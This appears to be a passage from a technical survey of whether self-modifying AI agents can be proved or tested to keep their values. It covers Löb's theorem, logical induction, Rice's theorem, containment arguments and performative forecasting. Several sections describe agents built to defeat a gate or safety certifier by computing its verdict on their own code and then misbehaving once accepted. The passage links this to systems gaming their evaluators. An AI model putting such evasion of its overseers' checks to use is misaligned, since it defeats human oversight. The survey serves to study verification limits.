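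The repair gives X′ less than full trust in its successors. X′ can prove that a proof will accompany every later program, but not that those proofs will be correct. Someone who already believes that T proves only truths can conclude at each step that the next program will accept chocolate. The repair is also brittle, as Payor says. For example, a program might accept successors whenever T proves that a proof of certification exists, without finding that proof. Anyone who trusts T would consider this program safe, yet X′ rejects it. Payor notes that someone proposed the same idea for the repair on a forum 13 years earlier.

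### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. As Demski and colleagues note, he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Such an agent first needs a way to hold beliefs about its own beliefs without contradicting itself, and Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed one, also in 2013.

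The difficulty they had to overcome comes from Alfred Tarski, who proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the new result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Let Pr assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about Pr. The authors require that

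if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

An agent with these beliefs is certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. The remaining imprecision is enough to avoid the paradox. Take a sentence L equivalent to "Pr(L) is less than 0.5". If Pr(L) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of L, so Pr(L) would be 1. If Pr(L) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that L is false, so Pr(L) would be 0. Pr(L) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that Pr(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives even odds on whether Pr(L) is below 0.5.

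The proof shows that such a Pr exists but gives no way to compute it, and Demski and colleagues accept that the system is not computationally feasible. Demski (2024), in *seeking collaborators*, raises a further difficulty with this work and with *reflective oracles*, a closely related device. Both let an agent represent itself by assuming a kind of prophecy, in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with that power can foresee everything its successor will do, so we learn little from it about how an agent could trust a successor it cannot predict.

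### Trust in future beliefs

A more realistic agent does not know all the consequences of its beliefs, and it changes its mind as it thinks for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. Each probability can be treated as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm's defining property is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these bets while risking only a limited amount.

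This leads the algorithm to trust its later beliefs. If today's price for a sentence were reliably lower than the price the algorithm expects to set next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. An algorithm that meets the criterion, called a *logical inductor*, therefore learns to set its current expectations equal to its forecasts of its later ones.

That condition alone is not enough for trust. Suppose an agent gives a sentence a probability of one half today, but expects that next week it will be certain of the wrong answer, whichever that is. Its expected future probability is still one half, but it does not trust its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, makes the same point. The inductor also satisfies a stronger condition. Assuming that its future self will give a sentence a probability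 above p, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about p now.

Here too, the agent can know its own beliefs only with limited precision. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when next week's inductor gives it a probability below one half. If today's inductor could assume with full precision that the future probability will be below one half, it would know that the sentence is true and would reject its future self's probability. The theorem therefore blurs the threshold slightly, so that a future probability very close to one half counts as partly above it.

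Logical inductors get much closer than proof-based agents to trusting a successor that has thought for longer, without having to foresee its conclusions. But the guarantees hold in the limit, as the number of days grows. Payor notes that beliefs can still go wrong along the way, as long as the total damage is finite, and Demski and colleagues describe an inductor's early beliefs as almost arbitrary. An agent that has to approve an edit on a particular day has no guarantee that its beliefs have settled by then. The theorems also cover only beliefs, and predicting whether an agent will leave its successor alone requires a rule for turning beliefs into choices.

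### Agents that maximise expected utility

Some familiar decision rules give an agent a reason to rewrite itself even though its goal stays the same. In an example from Demski and colleagues, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that chooses by its latest information refuses. If such an agent learned about the game beforehand, it would want to turn itself into one that pays. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes this motive by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

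Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. This agent gains nothing from modifying itself if the world responds only to what it does and not to how it thinks. The proof takes a few lines, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future action at the start never has to trust a later self.

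The other version chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and gets $5 instead of $10. An agent with this weakness has a reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't fail in this way.

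In the strongest of these theorems, the agent can either force a later choice by modifying itself or leave that choice to its later self. Forcing it can't be better if the agent expects its later self to make a choice at least as good as any it could dictate now. The agent reaches this conclusion from the rule its later self will follow, without needing to know which action that self will take, as the Vingean principle requires. The proof also assumes that each modification fixes the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications.

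The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that the agent can correctly value its later choice before knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still do so when it rates the result as equally good, and so lose a safety property that its utility function does not include.

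*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) replaces that assumption with a limit on error. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, it also overrates self-modification by at most ε. If the agent learns from the rewards it receives, its average error tends to zero over time, under further assumptions about how its choices interact.

An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose it makes an error of size 1 at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million steps it has made seven errors, an average of 0.000007 per step, and it will make more. That record would be excellent for most learning problems, but an agent that can change itself permanently may lose its goals through a single error at the wrong moment. Demski and colleagues expect that even the most realistic theorems will have to restrict self-modification,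 because a learning agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change.

In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still working on tiling, and thought the results were far from yielding practical advice. Demski also expected the clearest open problems to concern agents whose values are completely specified, which leaves out agents still learning what to value.

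### What the obstacle does not prevent

Löb's theorem does not imply that an agent's goals will change. If T proves only truths, Payor's program X never accepts a bad successor, but it also rejects many good ones, including a copy of itself. An agent that strictly followed such a rule would keep its goals by refusing to replace itself. The risk is that its designers would find the rule unworkable and relax it.

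The theorem still allows an outside observer to prove what the agent cannot. An observer who accepts both T and the claim that whatever T proves is true can prove that every chain of successors starting from X, however long, accepts chocolate. This stronger theory cannot prove its own reliability either, but the observer is not trying to approve a successor that uses it. A developer who accepts a slightly stronger theory than the agent does may therefore be able to determine whether the agent's successors will keep its goals.

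The agent itself can often avoid the obstacle if its check does not involve an open-ended search for proofs. One such check is the gate that calculates the toy agent's next w and compares it with one half. T proves by ordinary induction that w will stay at or above one half in every successor that keeps this gate. Löb's theorem does not apply because the argument makes no claim about what T can prove. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues more generally that if every modification to a program must carry a proof, we can prove properties of the whole system even though it inspects and rewrites itself. The difficulty returns when the agent may also replace the part that checks the proofs, as in the *Gödel machine*, a design that rewrites any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

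A designer could place the checker beyond the agent's reach. This may be hard in a trained system because, as Demski warns, nobody knows how to rule out that training has produced inner processes with their own aims regarding self-improvement. The obstacle does not arise in ordinary training, which does not require the network to prove anything. For both kinds of system, whether anyone outside can prove that values will persist depends on the design, and a proof for one design does not give a way to judge every change an agent might propose.

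## Can a general test tell whether a modification will preserve an agent's values?

A theorem from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation implies that, if agents can be arbitrary programs, no general test can tell whether a modification will preserve a chosen value property. Such a test would read any agent's code and a proposed change, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the agent will still have the property afterwards. It would therefore be a gate that is both sound and complete for every agent. The theorem does not imply that the behaviour of advanced agents is unpredictable, although some authors conclude that it does.

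### Rice's theorem

Give every program a number x, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes. This function may have gaps, since a program can run forever on some inputs without answering. A value property P is, as before, a set of such functions. P is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is:

if P is non-trivial, no algorithm answers correctly, for every x, whether φₓ is in P.

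Take the property "always answers and never outputs 0", where inputs and outputs are whole numbers and 0 stands for a forbidden action. Suppose a test for this property existed. We could then find out whether any machine M halts on any input w, by writing a program N that does the following on every input y:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If M finishes, output 1.

If M halts on w, N outputs 1 for every y, so it has the property. If M runs forever, N never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use the test to decide whether M halts on w, without running N, because the test needs only N's code. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the test cannot exist.

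The same proof works for every other non-trivial property. A program that runs forever on every input computes the *empty function*, which has no outputs. Step 2 should imitate a program that has P if the empty function lacks P, and a program that lacks P if the empty function has it. In the second case, N has P exactly when M never halts. "Never takes an action of kind X" belongs to the second case, because a program that never acts never does X.

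Moser and colleagues remark that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once the current agent is fixed, "better than the current agent" is a non-trivial property of the function the candidate computes.

Rice's theorem covers only questions about the function a program computes. Questions about its code or running time can be easy to answer. One example, from Gumbau Mezquita, is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Another, from the AI Alignment Forum article *Rice's Theorem*, is whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps.

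The article also notes that the theorem allows procedures that confirm a property when it holds but may never finish when it doesn't. For example, a tester who runs a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually see a 0 if the program ever outputs one, but can never confirm in this way that no 0 will appear. If the program has not yet produced an output for some input, the tester also can't tell whether it is slow or will never produce one.

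### Harmful and misaligned programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Their *harming problem* is to decide whether a program will harm humans when it runs on a given input, which may describe the whole state of the world. A perfect containment system would use the answer to block every harmful run and allow all the others. To prove the problem is undecidable, they describe a program that runs any given machine T on an input I and then harms people. They assume that T does no harm while it computes, because it has no contact with the outside world, so the program harms people exactly when T halts on I.

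To extend the argument to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They accept that approximate methods may still help, though with some errors. But they reject the usual remedy of formal verification, which proves properties of programs from restricted classes and has worked for applications such as train scheduling, because they think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

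These assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion. A machine that can only run the programs users type in and show the results on a screen can never launch a missile, even though no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the screen will ever show a result. The harming problem becomes undecidable only if a harmful act depends on the outcome of arbitrary computations, and being able to run such computations doesn't create that dependence. Nor does having a harmful operation in the language, since a program need not use every operation in its language.

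*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes the related objection that designers could build even a very capable AI system so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It also discusses Turing's remark, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote, that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People can carry out any program in this sense, but they choose what to carry out for reasons, which makes them partly predictable.

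*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a verifier could determine, for any AI model, whether it is aligned, meaning that all its outputs are acceptable. Melo and colleagues assume a computable *judge function* that takes each input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. This gives the verifier a complete and precise definition of acceptable behaviour, but by Rice's theorem it still could not verify every model, so the impossibility does not come from human values being vague. They stress that the result concerns *arbitrary* models, and they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of checking finished ones.

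A later version of the paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), argues that alignment becomes decidable for models that always halt. Its example is a neural network that does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of L bits. A verifier could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge function to each output. This is correct, but it requires a finite number of inputs as well as halting. A program that halts on every input can still violate the property on one of infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can rule this out for all such programs.

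### Undecidable does not mean unpredictable

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because only a whole class of questions can be undecidable. For one yes-or-no question about one program, either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. It is hard to find out which, but a proof may settle the question for a particular agent.

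A property can be undecidable for programs in general and still be easy to prove for a particular program. A comment on *Design Implement and Verify*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a program meant to add two numbers, *a* and *b*. The program first runs some Turing machine for *a* steps. It returns *a* + *b* if the machine has not halted, and *a* + *b* − 1 if it has. The program adds correctly for all inputs exactly when the machine never halts, so whether a program adds two numbers is undecidable. But someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds, and they can easily write one whose correctness they can prove.

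The reply from CSER similarly contrasts arbitrary programs with the particular ones that people want to use. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. The reply adds that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Real AI systems may still be hard to predict, it says, because complicated programs can have unintended consequences even if no theorem prevents us from foreseeing them.

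Fixing the program does not always remove the undecidability, however, because there may still be infinitely many inputs. For example, an agent might run any program a user sends it and take a forbidden action if that program halts. No algorithm can predict, for every possible message, whether this agent will take the forbidden action. Yet we know the agent lacks the property "never takes a forbidden action", since a user could send it a program that halts at once. A value property covers all of an agent's inputs together, and checking it can be easy even when no algorithm can predict the agent's response to every input.

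### A theorem about self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to agents that change themselves. His modification operator, Φ, computes the next program, Φ(x), from the current program x alone, without any input from experience. Let f be the function that x computes and f′ the function that Φ(x) computes. He defines PRESERVE as the set of programs x for which

f is in P if and only if f′ is in P.

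The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Programs that compute the same function before the modification also compute the same function after it.
- The empty function lacks P, and the modification turns it into a function that also lacks P.
- At least one program has P before the modification and lacks it afterwards.

Under these assumptions, PRESERVE is undecidable by Rice's theorem, because membership is a non-trivial property of f. Whether x belongs to PRESERVE depends only on f, since f determines f′. Membership is non-trivial because some programs belong and others do not. Programs that compute the empty function belong because they lack P both before and after modification, but a program that loses P does not belong.

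The assumption about the empty function excludes properties such as "never takes an action of kind X", but it is easy to relax, because the proof needs only some functions whose status the modification preserves and others whose status it changes. The assumption that equal functions stay equal is more restrictive. It holds for a modification that adds a final step to process the agent's outputs, but usually not for one that depends on how the code or the weights produce those outputs.

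The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary training, because two networks that behave identically before a training step can behave differently after it. For example, suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights 1 and 1, and the second has weights 2 and 0.5, so both return the input unchanged. Each is trained for one step on the input 1 with the target output 0, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.9 in the first network and 1.95 and 0.3 in the second, so the networks now multiply their inputs by 0.81 and 0.585. Showing that training is undecidable would require a different argument.

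In Gumbau Mezquita's model, anyone can compute the code of Φ(x) before the agent adopts it, so predicting whether the modified agent will have P is the same problem as testing that agent directly. He presents the result as a limit on knowing *beforehand* whether an agent will stay safe, but waiting until after the change does not make the problem easier. Predicting becomes harder than testing only when the modification also depends on experience that nobody has seen yet.

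### Agents that have the property now

PRESERVE also contains agents that lack the property both before and after the modification. A developer with a working agent may already have a proof that it has the property, and then needs to know only whether the modified agent will have it too. The undecidability of PRESERVE does not settle whether a general test exists for such agents, because the difficulty could lie in finding out whether an agent has the property before it is modified.

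Even then, no general test exists for some modifications. Let P again be "always answers and never outputs 0", and let the modification add 1 to every output of 2 or more and change every other output to 0. This modification satisfies all three assumptions because equal functions stay equal, the empty function stays empty, and an agent that always outputs 1 becomes one that always outputs 0.

Now take any machine M that starts on a blank tape, and build an agent that responds to an input y as follows:

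- It runs M for y steps.
- It outputs 1 if M has halted by then, and 2 otherwise.

Every agent built this way has the property now, because it stops after y steps and outputs only 1 or 2. Whether it keeps the property depends on M.

| Machine M | Outputs now | After one modification | After two modifications | Does the agent keep the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halts | 2 on every input | 3 on every input | 4 on every input | Yes, at every step |
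| Halts after k steps | 2 on inputs below k, 1 on all others | 3 on inputs below k, 0 on all others | 4 on inputs below k, 0 on all others | No, it fails after one modification |

A test that could identify which of these agents will keep the property could also identify which machines never halt. No such test can exist, even though every agent in the family provably has the property at the start. These agents always halt, both before and after the modification, so guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable when there is no limit on the inputs.

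Running the modified agent on many inputs may not help either. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states that halts after 47,176,870 steps. If M is this machine, the modified agent gives acceptable answers on every input below 47,176,870 and outputs 0 from there on. They also mention a six-state machine that halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and an agent built on that machine would pass every test anyone could carry out.

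### Does a certifiable agent have to stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion, which he calls the Safety-Generality Dichotomy. He states that, under the theorem's assumptions, no algorithm can decide whether an agent known to have P will still have it after the next modification. He also says an algorithm can certify that an agent will keep P only if the agent eventually stops changing its function. He regards such an agent as narrow, so he infers that nobody can permanently certify a general agent.

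His own example contradicts the claim about the next modification. The property in it is *totality*, which means answering on every input. The modification makes a program answer only on input 0 and run forever on all other inputs, so every total program loses the property after one step. For agents known to be total, an algorithm that always prints "no" is therefore correct. PRESERVE is still undecidable in this example, because it contains exactly the programs that are not total, and no algorithm can identify them all. The only difficulty is determining whether the agent has the property now, which the corollary assumes is already known.

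Certification also doesn't require an agent to stop changing. Suppose an agent always outputs 2, and each modification adds 1 to any output of 2 or more. After n modifications, the agent outputs n + 2 on every input, so its function changes at every step. Yet a short proof by induction shows that it will always answer and never output 0, however many times it is modified.

The argument also applies to agents more general than this one. Any program, however capable, can be given a time limit on each input and changed to output its usual answer plus 2, or just 2 if time runs out. The resulting agent always answers with at least 2, and the modification preserves this property. Agents with the property therefore form an invariant set, and anyone who can prove that an agent belongs to the set can certify it permanently. The example shows that an agent can be certified without first having to stop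 changing, but because the changes are superficial, it does not show that useful, open-ended self-improvement can be certified.

The theorem concerns every program, so it does not rule out an algorithm that is right only about the programs in one sequence of agents. Gumbau Mezquita therefore errs in arguing that an algorithm that certified every stage of a changing agent would decide PRESERVE. He also argues that separate certificates for each stage never add up to a certificate of persistence. This is true of separate checks, but induction proves the claim for all stages at once.

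The same problem affects his argument about supervision. He considers a series of AI systems, each of which checks the one below, and argues that the system at the top always remains uncertified. He assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in a disruptive way. Designers could instead fix a supervisor's code, so that its own function never changes. Rice's theorem would still prevent it from judging every possible agent correctly, however intelligent it was, but it could judge particular agents correctly.

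Only a weaker claim than the dichotomy holds. For some simple modifications, no algorithm can determine, for every agent that provably has a property now, whether it will keep the property after one step. Some other modifications that sometimes destroy the property do have such an algorithm. Even where none exists, this result does not rule out certifying a particular changing agent.

### Where forecasts remain possible

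A proof about a particular agent has to use some feature of that agent, such as never giving an output below 2. A given theory may not contain such a proof, even when the agent does keep the property. Let T be the theory in which a developer reasons, and let M be a program that searches all proofs in T for a contradiction. Suppose an agent is built to lose the property exactly when M halts. If T is consistent, M never halts, and the agent keeps the property through every modification. But T cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Adding the axiom that T is consistent gives a slightly stronger theory that can prove it. Gödel's theorem therefore limits forecasts about particular agents as well as general tests, although the agent in this example was deliberately built to be hard to judge.

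A general test can also exist for a restricted class of agents. Suppose M must be a two-symbol machine with at most five states. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, it was still unknown whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt. An online collaboration settled these cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine halts after more than 47,176,870 steps. A tester can therefore run M for that many steps and, if it has not halted by then, conclude that it never will. This test is sound and complete for every agent built on such a machine. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain for a closely related problem, such a result does not extend to machines of all sizes, because the algorithm must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

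Restricting the modifications can work even better. For example, a modification that adds 1 to every output except 0 turns 1 into 2 instead of 0. No agent then gains or loses the property, so PRESERVE contains all programs and the test only has to answer "yes". Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting an agent to a small set of permitted changes can avoid his theorem in this way, but that it also takes away some of the agent's capacity for self-improvement.

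A forecast that looks only a few modifications ahead must also limit the inputs and running time it considers. In the example with M, a single modification produces an undecidable question because the property covers infinitely many inputs. But running M for 1,000 steps shows whether the modified agent outputs 0 on any input up to 1,000. Moser and colleagues obtain a general guarantee of improvement in the same way, by limiting how long they evaluate each candidate and how many candidates they consider.

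Testing an agent on a limited set of inputs doesn't show how it will behave on others, even if a developer repeats the test after every modification and adds new inputs each time. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of agents in which the agent at step t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and incorrectly on all later ones. A developer who tests inputs 0 to t at each step will never see a failure, although every agent in the sequence violates the property being tested. He does not suggest that such a sequence is likely to occur by accident.

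Current language models already have some of these limits. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that a deployed model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision is not strictly Turing-complete, so it cannot carry out every possible computation. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to it. An agent built around such a model may have fewer limits. Melo and colleagues point out that developers usually stop each call to a model after a fixed number of steps, but an agent can call the model repeatedly in a loop with no guaranteed end. If the agent can also store unlimited information outside the model, the fixed context window no longer limits the computation as a whole.

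Physical agents have finite memory, but this makes a general test possible only if there is a limit on how large the memory may become. Gumbau Mezquita claims that a guarantee over finite systems of every size is undecidable, relying on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, we can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run of M, ending in a halt, on a grid of times and tape cells. Some finite grid satisfies the sentence exactly when M halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is false on all finite grids. The difficulty disappears if an agent's designers set a maximum size for all its later versions and limit its inputs, because only finitely many cases remain.

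## What if the agent can respond to the forecast?

An agent built around a machine that may never halt is hard to predict, but the forecast doesn't affect its behaviour. Other agents may learn what a forecaster expects of them and change their behaviour in response. Everyday forecasts already affect behaviour in this way. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. The opposite happens when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

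The worst case for a forecaster is an agent that sets out to prove the forecast wrong. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls people *contrapredictive* if they gain more from surprising a predictor than they could lose by picking a worse option. Suppose such a person has all the information the predictor uses, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that they would choose one option, they would choose another. So no correct prediction follows from that information, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret.

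### Programs that use their own code

To defy a forecaster in this way, a program has to run the forecaster on its own code. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always obtain its own code, even though this seems to require it to contain a complete copy of itself as well as the instructions for using that copy. His *recursion theorem* lets a programmer include the instruction "fetch my own full text" in any program. Formally, for every computable function f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. If f(e) is a program that does something with the text of e, then e behaves as if it had its own text.

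A program can obtain its own text if it is written in two parts. The first part only stores the text of the second part as data. The second part reads that data and puts a copy of it inside quotation marks to rebuild the text of the first part. It then joins the two texts to get the text of the whole program, which it can pass to any procedure, including a gate.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

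Moser and colleagues use the recursion theorem to defeat any gate. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current agent scores 0, so a good modification is one that scores 1. They construct a candidate, q, that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. It is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound.
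- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The same construction works for properties of an agent's values. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply it to agents made up of a language model and a computer on which the model can run programs. For any procedure that always labels an agent safe or unsafe, they construct an agent that runs a dangerous program if the procedure labels it safe and only a harmless one if the procedure labels it unsafe.

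Moser and colleagues accept that their proof techniques are old, but argue that their paper adds to Rice's theorem because the proof constructs a particular candidate that defeats a given gate. They see this as a formal counterpart of what happens when a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing its task well. They also extend the result from judging candidates to searching for them, and state the guarantee that limited evaluation gives.

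A gate that only has to be safe can reject q, which loses one good modification but lets nothing harmful through. Franco and Gershenson show that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must also fail to certify some safe ones. Their agent runs the certification method on itself for longer at each step, and switches to a dangerous program if the method ever certifies it. A method that never certifies an unsafe agent therefore can't certify this one, so the agent never switches and is safe. Anyone who knows that the method never certifies an unsafe agent can work this out.

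### Searching for improvements and tossing coins

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate. They define a *searcher* as a program that receives the code that generates the list, always halts, and returns an improvement from the list if there is one. They then construct a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of the current agent. The program q runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, it has returned a program that is not an improvement. If it returns a copy of the current agent or nothing, q is an improvement and the searcher has missed it. Computer-checked proofs of this theorem and the one about gates, written in Lean 4, accompany the paper.

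A gate can toss coins so that q can't compute its verdict in advance. But Moser and colleagues prove that if such a gate halts however the coins fall, its chance of error exceeds one third on at least one candidate. Suppose it didn't. Because the gate always halts, it has a longest possible run on each candidate, so a computer can try every sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. A gate without coins could then accept exactly those candidates for which this probability is at least one half. It would be right about every candidate, which the theorem about gates rules out.

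This calculation also lets a candidate q defeat the random gate. The candidate calculates its own probability of acceptance, then outputs 0 if that probability is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The gate is then wrong at least half the time on q, which is no better than guessing. Giving the gate a memory of earlier candidates does not help, because for every state of its memory, some candidate defeats it.

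### Announced forecasts that come true

Economists have faced a similar problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that a forecast can influence an event and still be correct.

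Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and let R(p) be its actual probability after the announcement. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Such a p, called a *fixed point* of R, always exists if R is continuous, meaning that R(p) has no sudden jumps as p changes. R(p) is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose an update has a 60% chance of spoiling an agent's goal if its developers take no special care. They take more care when they hear a higher forecast, so announcing a risk of p changes the actual risk to 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.6 lowers the risk to 0.3, which makes the forecast wrong. Announcing 0.4 makes the risk 0.4, so that forecast is correct. A forecaster who repeatedly announced the latest risk would announce 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4.

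The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster needs to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. In more complicated settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan finds in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

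Even a forecaster who knows R may prefer to announce an incorrect forecast. Forecasters are often penalized by the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. This encourages honesty about events they can't influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when the forecast does influence the event, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. In the example above, the correct forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 lowers the actual risk to 0.3875 and the expected penalty to about 0.239, so the forecaster does slightly better by overstating the risk.

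### An agent that does the opposite of a probability

A contrary agent makes every yes-or-no forecast wrong, but a probability forecast may still be correct. Suppose an agent that hears a probability p of misbehaving misbehaves with probability 1 − p. The forecast is correct only when p equals 1 − p, which means p must be one half. Scriven uses a response of this kind to argue that people can falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. If the predictor concludes that they will do something r% of the time, they do it (100 − r)% of the time. This response doesn't falsify a prediction of 50%.

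That forecast is *calibrated*, which means that events given a probability of one half happen half the time. If 1,000 agents of this kind are each told "one half", about 500 will misbehave. But the forecast can't help a gate choose which agents to accept and which to reject, because it is the same for every agent. A gate that rejects any agent with a risk above 5% will reject them all, and one that allows a risk of 50% will accept them all.

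A false forecast would be more useful here. If the forecaster announces that misbehaviour is certain, the agent is certain to behave. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that a predictor can control an agent by choosing what to tell it. This steers the agent but doesn't reveal what it will do, and it works only while the agent keeps responding as expected.

If the agent's response to the forecast has a jump, there may be no correct probability. Suppose the agent always misbehaves when the forecast probability of misbehavior is below one half, and never does otherwise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still achieve a kind of calibration by choosing the forecast at random. The forecaster could announce 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, and the agent would then misbehave half the time, matching the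 average forecast. A test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike would show almost no error, even though the agent always misbehaves after 0.499 and never after 0.501.

Perdomo also shows how to learn such forecasts from the responses to earlier ones, without knowing R. This answers Palacio-Vera's concern, but it requires many similar cases, and cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. A calibrated forecast may still be of little use. In one of Perdomo's examples, the event's actual probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to one half, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. The calibrated forecast stays close to one half and has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then almost always turn out as announced.

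### Conditions and escapes

Logicians call the argument that defeats the gate a *diagonal argument*. It requires the following:

- The forecaster always gives a definite answer.
- The agent can hear or calculate that answer before it acts.
- The agent can act in at least two ways, one that has the property in question and one that lacks it.
- The agent uses the answer to choose whichever makes the forecast wrong.

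The argument needs an agent that behaves badly once a gate has accepted it and behaves well because it expects rejection. The second behavior is much harder to imagine than the first. Moser and colleagues point out that whoever proposes modifications can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from earlier decisions or a reviewer's comments, without seeing its code. Generating candidates without any such information would block the construction, but they regard this as a strong restriction.

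An agent that only reacts to being told the verdict does not defeat a gate that tests a value property. If it takes a forbidden action whenever it receives the message "accepted", it lacks the property, so rejecting it is correct. The candidate q is different because it calculates the verdict itself, whatever input it receives.

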